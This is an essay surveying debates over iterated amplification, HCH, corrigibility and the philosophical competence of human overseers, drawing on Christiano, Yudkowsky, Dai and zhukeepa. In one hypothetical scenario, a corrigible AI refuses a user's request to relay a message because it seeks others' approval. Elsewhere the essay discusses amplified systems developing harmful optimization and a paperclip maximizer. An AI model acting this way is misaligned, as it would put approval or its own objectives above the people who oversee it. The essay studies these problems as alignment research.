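# Philosophical Competence and Human Safety Problems in Amplified Human Reasoning

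## Iterated amplification and the people inside it

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI to do work that people can't do or check on their own. A person supervises the AI with the help of its earlier versions, and the help grows with each round. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, developed the idea on his blog from 2016 onward. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, October 2018) gave the fullest technical account.

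A learning system needs a training signal, which is a measure of how well it is doing. In Go, a program can supply the signal by checking who won, and for labeling photographs, people can supply it. For setting economic policy or guarding a large computer network, no single person can show the right behavior or judge it promptly. Training a system on economic policy by waiting years for growth figures would be very slow. Developers may then use something easy to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system that optimizes hard for that number may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification is meant to build a signal for such tasks out of judgments that a person can make.

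### Two rounds on one question

Each round has two steps. In the amplification step, a human answers questions with the help of many copies of the current model. In the distillation step, developers train a faster model to reproduce what the helped human does. Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique from a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the cycle as a recursion, which in slightly tidied notation is:

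A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the human, A[0] is a weak starting model, and Amplify(H, A[n]) is the human working with copies of A[n]. H takes part in every round.

Suppose a household wants to know whether to sell the car and go by bus. The human, Hana, spends fifteen minutes on each question, and A[0] is little more than a calculator with a price list. In round one, Hana asks copies of A[0] what the car costs each year in fuel, insurance and repairs, and what two bus passes would cost. They answer $4,800 and $1,900. In her remaining time, she remembers that no bus goes to the cemetery where she tends her mother's grave on Sundays. She writes that selling would save about $2,900 a year, but that the family should keep the car if the Sunday visits matter more to them than the savings. Developers train A[1] on her answers to many such questions, and A[1] then produces similar answers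 quickly and without her.

In round two Hana gets the car question again, this time with copies of A[1] to help. She can ask them what the car costs once its falling resale value is counted, which regular trips would become impossible without it, what a taxi to the cemetery would cost, and how people who gave up a car feel about it a year later. Each reply takes the place of roughly a quarter of an hour of her own thought, and she can spend all of her fifteen minutes weighing the replies against each other. Developers train A[2] on the better answers produced this way.

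If Hana always asks four sub-questions, A[2] stands in for five Hanas, one directing the other four. A[3] stands in for 21, and A[10] for 349,525. Nobody assembles that many people, because each round adds only one layer. Christiano and colleagues describe the hoped-for result as an approximation to an exponentially large team of copies of H. The finished model doesn't have to work through the sub-questions one by one, and may learn shortcuts.

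Their version differs from the Hana story in two ways. First, the model starts out answering at random, so the human is effectively alone at first and the model learns only to copy the simplest answers. Second, developers record the human's decisions about which sub-question to ask next and what to conclude, and train another model, H′, to predict them. H′ then produces most of the training data in the human's place. Developers keep updating H′ because the human's decisions change as the first model's replies change.

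### Where the judgment comes in

The method resembles AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by searching ahead with its current network and then training the network on the results. In AlphaZero, the rules of the game determine who won. Iterated amplification has no such external objective, and Christiano and colleagues write that "the objective is implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". In Hana's case, it is implicit in what she thinks to ask, which replies she believes, and how many dollars a Sunday at the grave is worth to her. That dollar figure is a value judgment, and no outside score corrects her if she gets it wrong. A designer also uses judgment in choosing the training questions, which have to cover every sub-question that might come up. Once the model is very capable, the human might even let it think up the sub-questions.

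The 2018 experiments used a hand-written algorithm instead of a human to split questions into sub-questions. The model learned five toy tasks, including finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. It learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems. This is decent evidence that the loop can run without an external score and stay stable. But as the three researchers acknowledge, the experiments shed no light on whether humans can break up interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI said in its announcement that an actual human "introduces complications" and that it planned to add one in future.

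### HCH, the imagined limit

With perfect distillation and endless rounds, iterated amplification would reach a limit called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano had already named this limit in January 2016, in a short post that he republished on the AI Alignment Forum as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In HCH, a person has a machine that answers each question exactly as she would answer it with access to the same machine. So Hana consults a copy of Hana, who consults further copies, and so on.

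The definition of HCH refers to itself, so more than one thing may satisfy it. A commenter called cousin_it pointed out under the republished post that HCH is a fixed point of a process that probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, if Hana repeated whatever the machine told her, any answer would satisfy the definition. Cutting the tree off at some depth removes the ambiguity, because the Hanas at the bottom have to think for themselves. A finite number of training rounds corresponds to a tree of finite depth.

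Christiano proposed HCH as the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment". Hana's quick answer about the car suffers from too little time and information. HCH provides more of both without bringing in an outside standard, because every judgment in the tree is one that Hana herself would make. It is also exact, unlike "what Hana would think if she were wiser". In a 2018 reply to a critic, Christiano added, as a reason for confidence, that he thinks humans will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each has only a short time.

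The version of Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* on the reference site Arbital calls HCH "a pretty problematic model" that has few rivals. Nobody can build the endless tree, so he also defined versions that might be built, in which a prediction algorithm, a reinforcement learner or a market estimates what the person would say. He thought that, in the best case, these versions would be as capable as the predictor, learner or market behind them and still match the person's enlightened judgment, "at least when the human is suitably prudent and wise". But he noted that the more guarded the human is, the less the system can do, and he left open whether a prudent human could have both safety and capability.

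### Intent alignment and corrigibility

Christiano uses "alignment" more narrowly than many writers do. In Christiano (2018), *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, an AI A is aligned with a human H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", which is now usually called intent alignment. The definition covers the AI's motive, not its knowledge or skill. In his example, an AI that buys apples because it thinks H likes them is still aligned, even though H prefers oranges. An aligned AI can also make moral errors, and the definition covers correcting them only insofar as H wants them corrected. He treats "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy" as separate problems, partly because he considers them much less urgent. He concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise, and that "what H wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying".

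Corrigibility is about keeping people able to put things right. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses the word in the broadest possible sense, for an AI that helps its overseer (the human whose judgments train it) find out whether she built the right AI, correct her mistakes, stay informed, clarify her own preferences, keep effective control, and ensure that all of this continues. The word often refers to narrower behavior, such as letting someone press the off switch. In the example of Hana's car, an assistant that wrongly believes she wants to sell, and is sincerely trying to serve her, has the right intent. A corrigible assistant would also have told her before the sale and left her free to call it off.

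Christiano argues that corrigibility is self-correcting. An agent that slightly misunderstands its overseer's wishes still knows that she wants it to understand them better, so it works toward that and prefers to build successors that do the same. He calls this a broad basin of attraction, and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. The agent only has to start close enough to corrigibility, and no later step may take it out of the basin. He also thinks the agent needs only modest knowledge of what its overseer values. It can predict that she wants it to stop when she presses the button, or that she does not want it to lie to her, without a detailed model of everything else she values.

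Christiano hopes that iterated amplification will preserve corrigibility, and he argues for this by induction. The human is corrigible. If A[n] is corrigible, then the human and many copies of A[n] form a corrigible system, and if distillation preserves that property, A[n+1] is corrigible too. The larger system's values may drift a little, but Christiano expects it to keep noticing and managing the drift as long as the drift is too small to break corrigibility. He called the argument "not at all formal" and granted that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against robustness failures. For those he had two further ideas. Security amplification combines copies into a system that is harder to corrupt with hostile inputs than one copy, and reliability amplification combines them into a system that fails at random less often.

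The induction starts with a claim about a person, H. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who became one of Christiano's most regular critics, explained this in a comment under Armstrong's post. The models are supposed to learn from H something like trying to help the user and keep the user in control, so H must already be trying to do that. Dai wrote that the approach is not going to work if H is a religious fanatic.

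### Philosophical competence

Hana's car question depends partly on whether a promise to a dead person still binds, because she promised her mother, who has since died, that she would tend the grave every Sunday. No further information, experiment or proof will settle this, but some answers seem better thought out than others. Philosophical competence is the ability to reach good answers to questions like this one.

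Metaphilosophical competence is the ability to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad, and so to get better at it. Suppose one of the copies argues to Hana that a broken promise wrongs someone only if it harms them, and that nothing can harm the dead, so the promise has lapsed. A person with metaphilosophical competence would notice that the same argument seems to rule out a duty to respect wills, and would go back to check the premises. She might still accept the conclusion, because the skill lies in judging how far to trust the argument. Philosophical and metaphilosophical competence overlap in practice, because asking what makes philosophical reasoning good is itself a philosophical question.

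Critics of amplification fear three kinds of failure in the human, and the car question can illustrate each. The first is philosophical error, in which Hana accepts the bad argument about promises and so does every copy of her. The second is value drift, a gradual change in a person's or system's values that they would not have endorsed beforehand. Over many rounds, the team might come to treat saving money as the whole point of household decisions, through shifts too slight for anyone to object to. The third is corruption by unusual inputs or by power. The wording of a sub-answer might, by design or by accident, move Hana for reasons she would reject if she saw them. Or the questions might stop being about cars, and she might find herself deciding for a country. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai described this third fear in machine learning terms. Learning systems tend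 to go wrong on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool them, and under distributional shift, when they face situations unlike those they were trained on. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be exempt, and he called such weaknesses "human safety problems".

### The exchanges of 2016 to 2018

The criticism began in comments, including Dai's, on Christiano's blog posts while the method was still taking shape. The post on HCH appeared on 29 January 2016 and the one on corrigibility on 10 June 2017.

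The debate over amplification sharpened in the spring of 2018. On 16 March Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote up his doubts, which he published with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs as Yudkowsky (2018), *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. His main worry was that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were legitimate but disagreed about how hard they were. By the end of that month Christiano was running a prize for criticisms, called "Prize for probable problems". In the prize thread he gave the rule of thumb that a problem was out of scope if it would also occur with a secure human in the AI's place.

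Armstrong's critique had appeared by 30 March 2018. Dai asked in a post on 1 April whether an AI can learn corrigibility safely. Christiano published his definition of alignment on 7 April, and Armstrong published *The limits of corrigibility* on 10 April. *Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment* (2018), by a forum writer using the name zhukeepa, challenged the separation that Christiano's definition makes.

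The technical paper came out in October, and in November the AI Alignment Forum began republishing the blog posts as a sequence, which brought them new readers. In December Dai published *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, in which he generalized the scattered worries about the overseer into a claim about human beings. Both posts are now listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page. The dispute over corrigibility also continues. *Against Corrigibility* appeared in June 2026, nine years after the text it links to.

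## Thought experiments about amplifying one person

zhukeepa, who argued in 2018 that nobody can separate alignment from metaphilosophical competence, began with an imaginary button. Someone presses it and names a human being, and that person becomes 1,000,000,000,000,000 times more powerful. zhukeepa left the details vague. Roughly, the person thinks much faster, becomes more intelligent and gains enough resources to overpower the rest of the world with ease. The exercise is to try one name after another and ask whether something irreversibly terrible follows. With some names zhukeepa thought it would. He found this notable because these people grew up in human societies, carry human genomes and almost certainly care how humanity fares.

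Iterated amplification quickly reaches numbers like this. If Hana keeps asking four sub-questions each time, A[26] stands in for about 1.5 quadrillion of her, more than the button provides. The comparison is loose, though, because the button produces one person with a continuous memory and control of the world, while the tree consists of copies of Hana who each think for fifteen minutes and return an answer.

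zhukeepa worried that the person would do something that nobody could undo, such as committing genocide, building a superintelligence without grasping the danger, or rearranging society so that it could never change its mind again. He also worried that the person would settle on a badly wrong conclusion and stay there.

### Epistemic pits

zhukeepa called a wrong conclusion of this kind an epistemic pit. It is a critical mistake that its holder would need an enormous or infinite amount of time to update away from. His example was a religious leader. If any religious leader received that much power, he thought it more likely than not that the whole world would stay religious forever. He didn't expect the extra intelligence to help much, because intelligence needn't come with rationality or philosophical skill. The example assumes that religion is false, but a believer could run it with a militant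 atheist and get the same worry.

Humanity as a whole has not obviously fallen into a permanent pit, and zhukeepa thought this was because no single ideology has ever dominated the world. In his model, good ideas pass from reasonable people to a few powerful people who listen to them, then to other powerful people, and then to everyone else. A person with permanent and decisive power has much less reason to listen, so the chain breaks there. He thought this would happen if, for example, the Islamic State took control.

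Nobody has a good way to tell whether they are in a pit. One commenter pointed out that a pit is by definition a conclusion people don't abandon however long they think, and that a correct conclusion has the same property. Another asked what would happen if someone went back to 1600 to argue against slavery, with proof that later generations had rejected it. People would probably take the proof as a sign of human decline. A third thought humanity is already in several pits without noticing, and gave the example that nearly everyone lacks Buddhist enlightenment. Most readers will disagree with that example, but they can't use their disagreement as evidence against it.

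*My take on agent foundations*, a post by zhukeepa from the same spring, proposed a formal answer based on logical induction. This theory, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The reasoner's probabilities work like prices in a market. A contract on a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. Simple programs called traders buy and sell at these prices. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

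Suppose a reasoner is stuck in a pit, and every day it prices at 30 cents some new statement of a kind that always turns out true. A trader that buys one contract a day makes 70 cents each time. A permanent pit therefore gives some trader endless profit. zhukeepa concluded that a reasoner avoids being stuck in any pit in the limit if and only if it meets the criterion.

The criterion only applies in the limit, so a reasoner could spend ten million years in a pit and still meet it, although zhukeepa's definition of a pit includes mistakes that take a huge but finite time to correct. The traders also need contracts that pay out. Proofs can settle arithmetic, but no proof will settle whether Hana's promise to her dead mother still binds her. Nobody can run the test on a religious leader, either. The criterion defines one kind of permanent error quite neatly, but it doesn't help anyone decide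 which person the button should amplify.

### A pit with everyone's approval

zhukeepa also imagined a case in which people reach a bad end without ever objecting to a step along the way. A small team builds a corrigible AI just as humanity is about to destroy itself. The AI defuses the crisis, cures diseases and offers people a place in a virtual world, and before long 90 percent of them have moved in. They ask for greater intelligence and better states of mind, and eventually they all choose to sit in blissful calm for the rest of eternity. Back on Earth, the last moral philosopher notices that wild animals are suffering and asks the AI to tell the others. It refuses. It concedes that they would have wanted to help the animals if they had thought about it beforehand, but they now strongly disapprove of any disturbance, and developers built it to seek their approval.

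The story involves no hostile AI. zhukeepa originally claimed that the AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men, but dropped the claim after a commenter objected that the AI chooses actions a person would approve of when shown them, not actions that will make the person more approving later. zhukeepa still expected the AI to push people in some undesirable direction, since a person can end up almost anywhere by following a long series of suggestions, each of which they enthusiastically endorse.

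Another commenter complained that the story had little to do with AI, since a civilization that never built one, but slowly became smarter and invented better technology, could end the same way. zhukeepa agreed that it could, particularly if one group with one ideology gained control. The worry therefore extends beyond AI. With an obedient AI, the outcome depends on the philosophical judgment of the people giving the orders rather than the AI's own, and their judgment could fail as they gained power, even if the increase were less than a quadrillionfold.

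### Fewer than a hundred people

In the comments under his post, zhukeepa asked readers how many people alive they would trust with the button. He guessed that fewer than 100 people would have a better than 50 percent chance of avoiding irreversible catastrophe. He hadn't thought about it much and wouldn't have been surprised to revise the number to below 10, or to zero. He said he held all these intuitions weakly.

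It seemed obvious to zhukeepa that an angsty teenager might kill everyone. So might a naive negative utilitarian, who thinks that only reducing suffering matters and concludes that a world without living things would be best. But a standard that only 100 people meet must also exclude many kind and sensible adults, and two of his assumptions help explain why.

A reader of *My take on agent foundations* objected that "metaphilosophical competence" properly means the ability to reason about how to do philosophy, but that zhukeepa's use of the term also included general rationality and skill at philosophy itself. Zhukeepa accepted that he used the term this broadly. He thought the three abilities blur together, so that having enough of one gives a person enough of the others. He saw philosophy as similar to science with very sparse and noisy data, where the data are intuitions and a good theory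 fits most of them.

The reader was not convinced, and the counterexamples are decent. Someone could discover a method for doing philosophy but be unable to carry it out efficiently. A robot could work out what rational behavior is but have no motive to behave that way. People also start with different philosophical intuitions, and rationality doesn't obviously supply good ones. If the reader is right, a person has to pass several partly independent tests, which makes it more plausible that few people qualify, but also makes it harder to say what is being counted.

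zhukeepa's idea of catastrophe was wide too. He said elsewhere that he considers a future in which humans survive but waste most of what they could have achieved about as bad as extinction, and he acknowledged that this is probably an unusual position. By that standard, a kindly ruler who gives everyone a comfortable and rather shallow eternity has failed.

zhukeepa did consider an easier way to pass. A person who wasn't yet competent might know enough to do nothing at first except work out what good philosophical reasoning is, and then build a successor guaranteed to have it. He doubted there would be time for this, because someone who had to deal with nuclear threats and synthetic viruses in the meantime might make irreversible decisions before finishing the philosophy. He would still feel good about pressing the button if humanity were otherwise clearly about to annihilate itself.

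### The reply that over one percent would pass

The most persistent critic in the comments asked whether giving power to the 100th person on zhukeepa's list would be much worse than the current situation, and if so why. zhukeepa said it would probably be better, since he was also pessimistic about the current situation. The only advantage he saw in waiting was that metaphilosophy would advance, so whoever eventually got the power would start from a stronger position. When the critic asked about the 1000th person, zhukeepa did expect a catastrophic pit, and he gave the example of the religious leader.

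The critic therefore needed a reason why ordinary history handles philosophical questions better than a powerful and moderately sensible person would, and he suggested three. Perhaps people rarely come up with better ways of reasoning but can recognize them, so progress depends on a large and diverse population. Perhaps people can't recognize them, but better views win out over time because they spread more easily or the people who hold them do better. Or perhaps progress comes "one funeral at a time", as the old die and the young start with fewer preconceptions.

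The critic argued that a person with the button could have any of these. Someone who believed in diversity could create many people to generate ideas, and someone who believed in competition could let rival views compete and accept the winning one. A believer in generational change could raise the next generation in a safe and supportive world and then hand over power. The critic guessed that over 10 percent of people would endorse one of these views and act on it, and that their much greater ability would let them do it better than humanity does by accident.

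A simpler version needs no theory of progress. The critic thought over 1 percent of people would use the power to leave the world's deliberation on its current course. If that course is acceptable, then over 1 percent of people are safe to amplify. Many of them would also make easy improvements, such as preventing nuclear war. The critic could understand the view that many people would be hasty and careless with such power, but not the view that practically everyone would.

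The critic also objected that if zhukeepa thinks ordinary history has some special way of finding good answers, that is itself a bold metaphilosophical claim, and it's odd to be confident about it while trusting almost nobody's judgment on similar questions. The critic asked, too, why present-day researchers should be able to solve the foundational problems when a vastly more intelligent person could not. zhukeepa answered that he wouldn't trust anyone to make enough progress without a strong enough base to begin with. That is coherent, but it assumes that extra intelligence can't build the base.

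### From a hundred to seventy-six million

About 7.6 billion people were alive in 2018, so 1 percent of them is 76 million. zhukeepa's upper limit was 100, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 760,000. Even the critic's caricature of zhukeepa's position, that 99.99999 percent of people would usually mess up, leaves 760 safe people, more than zhukeepa allowed.

Part of this gap probably reflects a profound disagreement about human nature, but the count is also extremely sensitive to where the threshold is set. Suppose, with invented figures, that today's course has a 45 percent chance of avoiding irreversible catastrophe. Then all 76 million people who would leave things alone score 45 percent and fail a test that requires better than even odds. If ruling out nuclear war raises their chances to 55 percent, they all pass. A modest change of opinion about the present can therefore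 change the count by tens of millions, even if opinions about people stay the same.

The critic judged safety relative to the status quo, while zhukeepa's test as he stated it was absolute. But this difference doesn't fully explain their disagreement. In his remark about the 1000th person, zhukeepa expected people well below the top of his list to make things worse than they are now if given power, which contradicts the premise that over 1 percent would leave things alone.

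That premise is the weakest part of the critic's argument. Many people might say today that they would leave the world to its own deliberation, but it's less clear that they would keep to it after years of watching others make what looked to them like terrible mistakes that they could quickly fix. Leaving things alone is also harder than it sounds for someone who can overpower everybody, since others will adjust what they say to please that person. But the critic's argument needs only 1 person in 100 to manage it, while zhukeepa's requires that almost nobody does. On those numbers alone, the critic's position seems easier to defend, at least if "safe" means no worse than now.

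Even if exactly 1 percent of people are safe, pressing the button may not be a good idea, because a person chosen at random would be unsafe 99 times in 100. A commenter noted that the hard part may be judging who has a good enough start, which probably already takes a fair amount of metaphilosophical competence. Iterated amplification has the same selection problem, because someone has to choose H. The commenter also gave a reason for preferring ordinary history even if it has no special virtue. Ordinary history has a record of philosophical progress, though slow and with reversals, and nobody has tried the alternative.

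### Whether better decisions bring better values

One commenter thought that the button combined two separate fears. People might distrust an amplified person's motives, as they would those of a selfish person or a sociopath, or they might distrust how the person makes decisions. The commenter said amplification seems unlikely to fix bad motives but might well fix poor decision-making, so a sensible chooser would look mainly for someone with decent values.

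A commenter in the thread replied that values often grow out of decision-making. For example, a man might behave selfishly because he thinks everyone else is selfish. People then treat him coldly, which seems to prove him right. If he understood this loop, he might try being generous, find that others were generous back, and gradually stop being selfish. But he could become vastly more intelligent without noticing the loop, especially if he believed his values were fixed. The commenter expected amplification to improve most people's decisions substantially, but usually not enough.

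The original commenter answered with a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI can keep getting better at making decisions without ever wanting anything else. Humans would say it was in a pit, but its knowledge need not be flawed. Whether better thinking improves values therefore depends on the thinker's psychology, and what holds for humans may not hold for an AI.

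Each example seems right about some values, since some values rest on beliefs and others don't. Hana might visit her mother's grave because she believes that the promise binds her, and then an argument about promises could change her mind. Or she might go because she loves being there, and no number of copies of her would find an error in that. Predicting what amplification would do to her requires knowing her reason, which she may not know herself.

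A related objection was that nobody understands philosophical mistakes well enough to say when someone is making one. The angsty teenager says that he wants everyone dead. If he wants this only on condition that the moon is made of green cheese, and he hasn't checked, he is plainly mistaken. Without a factual condition like that, the tests for a mistake are unreliable. Someone might talk him out of it, but a skilled persuader can talk some people into anything, so his change of mind may reflect the persuader's skill as much as any mistake of his own. Later regret is also unreliable, because a person who rewired his own brain to care only about paperclips would be satisfied with the many paperclips that resulted.

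The same commenter challenged zhukeepa's assumption that nearly everyone cares about the future of humanity. A tenth-century monk might have hoped that Judgment Day would come soon, and a warlord might have hoped that his tribe would conquer its neighbors. Both would have cared about some humans, but neither would have wanted what a modern reader would recognize as humanity's well-being.

The slavery example led to a similar argument. One participant said it couldn't illustrate an epistemic pit, because accepting slavery was a moral error, not a factual one. Another replied that a person who learned to see the fear in a slave's eyes would probably behave differently, and that this is a kind of learning. A third tried to reconcile them by suggesting that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power may be able to separate facts from values cleanly, but that humans, and any AI people could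 actually build, can't. The participant who had brought up slavery eventually switched to a clearer example, the belief that the Earth is 6,000 years old.

The retreat is understandable, but it excludes the cases that matter most for amplification. Anyone with a quadrillion times more power could date a rock, but more thinking might never settle disagreements about matters like the moral status of slaves or animals, where critics and defenders can't agree on what would count as a mistake.

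### A short warning, and company

How the person receives the power might matter as much as who the person is. One commenter asked whether the person would first get a five-minute lecture on the dangers of value lock-in, the permanent fixing of whatever values someone holds at the time. The commenter also imagined a control panel for the universe and asked whether it would be easier to find the button that tells the person what they would think after more reflection or the button that turns everything into their favorite thing.

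The respondent doubted that lectures would help, since people have already given short lectures on the dangers of building superintelligence, with little effect. The respondent also thought that even someone who pressed the reflection button would probably get stuck in a pit without realizing it. This is a fair objection to lectures but a less convincing one to control panels, because the commenter's panel changes what the person does by default every day. No one in the discussion offered evidence that defaults would matter little.

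Another commenter put the number of safe people at zero, because anyone in that position would go mad from solitude. If their psychological stability were guaranteed, the commenter thought about 90 percent of adults would be good at achieving their goals, provided they became more intelligent and didn't merely think faster. Those goals could include an authoritarian regime that lasts forever, so the 90 percent is an estimate of competence and isn't comparable to zhukeepa's estimate of safety.

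The commenter expected people's goals to change as they learned more, and thought they would probably end up with their values on reflection, whatever those turned out to be. The other participant used the phrase more strictly, to mean what a person would value after climbing out of every pit and then thinking for a long time about what they value. In this strict sense, a religious person's values on reflection would include true beliefs, since religious people rely on logic in everyday life, but the actual person might never get there. The two disagreed partly about the definition, and also about how reliably real people's thinking leads them toward their values on reflection in the strict sense.

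Solitude is a problem with the button more than with amplification. Yudkowsky's more hopeful case, a civilization made of copies of one good person, at least provides company, and the proposals for an idealized human try to protect the person's stability directly by keeping them in a safe and familiar setting. But company would not address the other answer of zero, which came from a commenter who doubted that any human brain would be safe at that scale, because its parts might stop working together if some grew stronger relative to others. Nobody in the thread explained how the parts would grow, and nobody could have, because the button's details were left open.

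### How much weight the guesses can bear

Answers in the thread ranged from zero to tens of millions, and none came with a method. Nobody has met a person with anything like this much power. Dictators come closest, but they still depend on generals, tax collectors and food supplies, and they eventually die. People's intuitions about the button probably come from judging acquaintances and politicians at ordinary scale, then extending the judgment by fifteen orders of magnitude. A number obtained this way deserves very little confidence, as zhukeepa said of his own.

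Intuition is enough to support the weaker claim that being human, with human values, doesn't guarantee safety. Almost anyone who tries the thought experiment can think of somebody they would not amplify, and a single such person is a counterexample. Since iterated amplification starts from a human, its defenders need some reason to trust the particular H, or the arrangement around H. Christiano's induction doesn't supply that reason, because it starts from the assumption that H is corrigible.

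zhukeepa hoped for something more from the exercise. He suspected that the number of people someone would trust with the button is a major reason for their wider views on AI safety. People who think that many humans would pass would tend to expect that machine learning methods can produce a safe AI, and people who think that almost nobody would pass would put metaphilosophy first. This is why he asked for guesses about the difficulty of alignment as well. At least one answer fitted, from the commenter who thought no human brain would be safe at that scale and had an intuition that alignment is very hard. A handful of forum comments can't test such a claim, and the commenter who brought up the paperclip maximizer gave a reason to doubt it, which is that people may judge humans by one model of the mind and AI systems by another.

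Some plans do depend on the answer. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* reports several researchers' privately stated views, including those of one unnamed person who expects the first very capable AI to gain a large lead over its rivals. This person thinks that if the AI is aligned, it could quickly develop a way to upload human minds to computers and then defer to the uploads on philosophical questions. Someone would have to choose whom to upload, and the plan works only if those people reason well enough to deserve the deference while running on new hardware, with the world waiting for their conclusions.

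## Arguments about assembling many short-lived helpers

A person amplified by zhukeepa's button can think for as long as they like, while Hana and her copies each have only fifteen minutes and don't remember the last question. Even if Hana shows good sense in each fifteen-minute session, it doesn't follow that the combined work of 349,525 sessions will be sensible.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

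Yudkowsky's doubts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* start from Christiano's answer when asked what the team would look like if nobody compressed it into a trained model. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other such people, with nobody holding the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

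The name refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English follows written rules for shuffling pieces of paper, and the papers that come out are in good Chinese. Searle thought the whole arrangement understands Chinese no better than the man does. Yudkowsky thinks it may well understand Chinese, and that the man's own wishes then don't affect what it does. If it orders dinner in Chinese, the man can't make it order the dish he likes. Similarly, a large system could do harm even if every person in it is kind.

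On this view, people's good intentions can guide their work only to the extent that they understand it. Suppose someone trains many decent people to operate the parts of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program by following simple rules. Their decency doesn't affect what the program does. Letting them break the rules whenever they see fit wouldn't help much, because they can't tell whether a given step serves a good end or a bad one.

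Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, and said his argument never assumed they did. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that search hard for whatever scores well on some measure. He hopes to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimization, and repeat. One commenter found this unbelievable, since even ordinary people who work for others pursue aims of their own. Christiano replied that evolution had put those people under huge optimization pressure, and that removing the pressure was his goal, not something he claimed to have done. He said it could return if the humans deliberately optimize to keep up with competitors, if ideas spread among them because they are catchy rather than good, or if a human sometimes starts scheming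 toward a harmful end, at random or in particular situations.

All of these involve the people in the tree, so the argument holds only if they have more than good intentions. Christiano says this explicitly in another post, *Universality and security amplification*. Suppose Hana is helping a stranger and asks one copy what the stranger wants, then asks another which action is best according to those wants. Both questions look harmless, but together they create something that pursues a guess about the stranger's values and has no reason to let the stranger correct it. To avoid this, Hana has to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble. Christiano thought a paranoid person might conceivably manage this when he wrote the post, but he was optimistic only because he expected theoretical progress.

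Another commenter compared the tree to a company. Companies produce things that no single employee could, and they behave only moderately badly, perhaps because the executives understand the whole plan fairly well. This is probably the best everyday evidence for Christiano's side. However, executives stay for years and see how their decisions turn out, while the Hana at the top of the tree reads about ten replies and finishes within a morning.

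### What a worker can learn in a day

As an example of a task he thought such a team could not do, Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. A training program changes a network's settings to reduce its errors, and it can do this better by using both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. The Hessian is the table of these changes. Hessian-free optimization uses the information in this table without writing it out, because the table is far too large for a big network.

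He picked it because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for an engineer to use. People can understand a second derivative as acceleration, but here they need real calculus, and someone who doesn't know calculus would be very unlikely to invent a helpful comparison. His workers know arithmetic, can reach algebra by the end of the day, and then stop existing. He didn't see how they could produce the method unless each acted as "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". He also understood that the first agents would be less bright than an average person, and he wasn't sure that one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent fire or the wheel.

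Christiano's answer was to run the experiment, though on other tasks, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can divide up thinking. In the comments he described how knowledge might be spread across people, with one person holding constraint A on a theory, another holding constraint B, and a third reasoning about "the theory that satisfies both" without having either constraint in mind. He claimed that anything people can formalize can be distributed like this, and that intuition mainly gets them to the same conclusions faster.

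The most useful comment estimated how much time each helper needs. The commenter thought 100,000 scientists with a week each could plausibly replace one scientist working for a year, but that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not replace one with a week, despite having nearly ten thousand times as much working time in total. Someone with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others found and still have time to add something. Someone with ten minutes can't, so the knowledge has to be stored in the messages between people, who become "human transistors" running a mind that none of them understands. Hana has only fifteen minutes, so she has the same problem.

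Some philosophical work seems to fit into a short session, and some doesn't. In fifteen minutes, a copy can notice that an argument against keeping promises to the dead would also abolish wills. That isn't enough time to evaluate an argument that takes a whole book to lay out, and a copy who reads a summary of the book is judging the summary rather than the full argument.

Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to divide such tasks fairly, and if so, he was optimistic that good demonstrations would appear within one or two years. Two years later, a reader suggested that none had appeared. Christiano answered that progress was reasonable on easier questions but much slower than he had hoped. Ought, a research nonprofit, ran trials of divided reasoning in those years. The delay counts somewhat against the optimistic view, though Christiano mostly revised his views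 about people and institutions.

### Thinking longer without a scorekeeper

Yudkowsky also asked what signal would show whether an amplified system is improving. He imagined a neural network that plays Go and chooses slightly better moves when it runs longer. An engineer trains a second network to directly produce the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the second network from that state, and repeats the process. If the original would have stopped improving at some point, so will its successors, because they have no outside score to identify bad moves. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, avoids this problem because it is trained on game results, which the rules determine.

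Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects humans to converge on good enough answers eventually.

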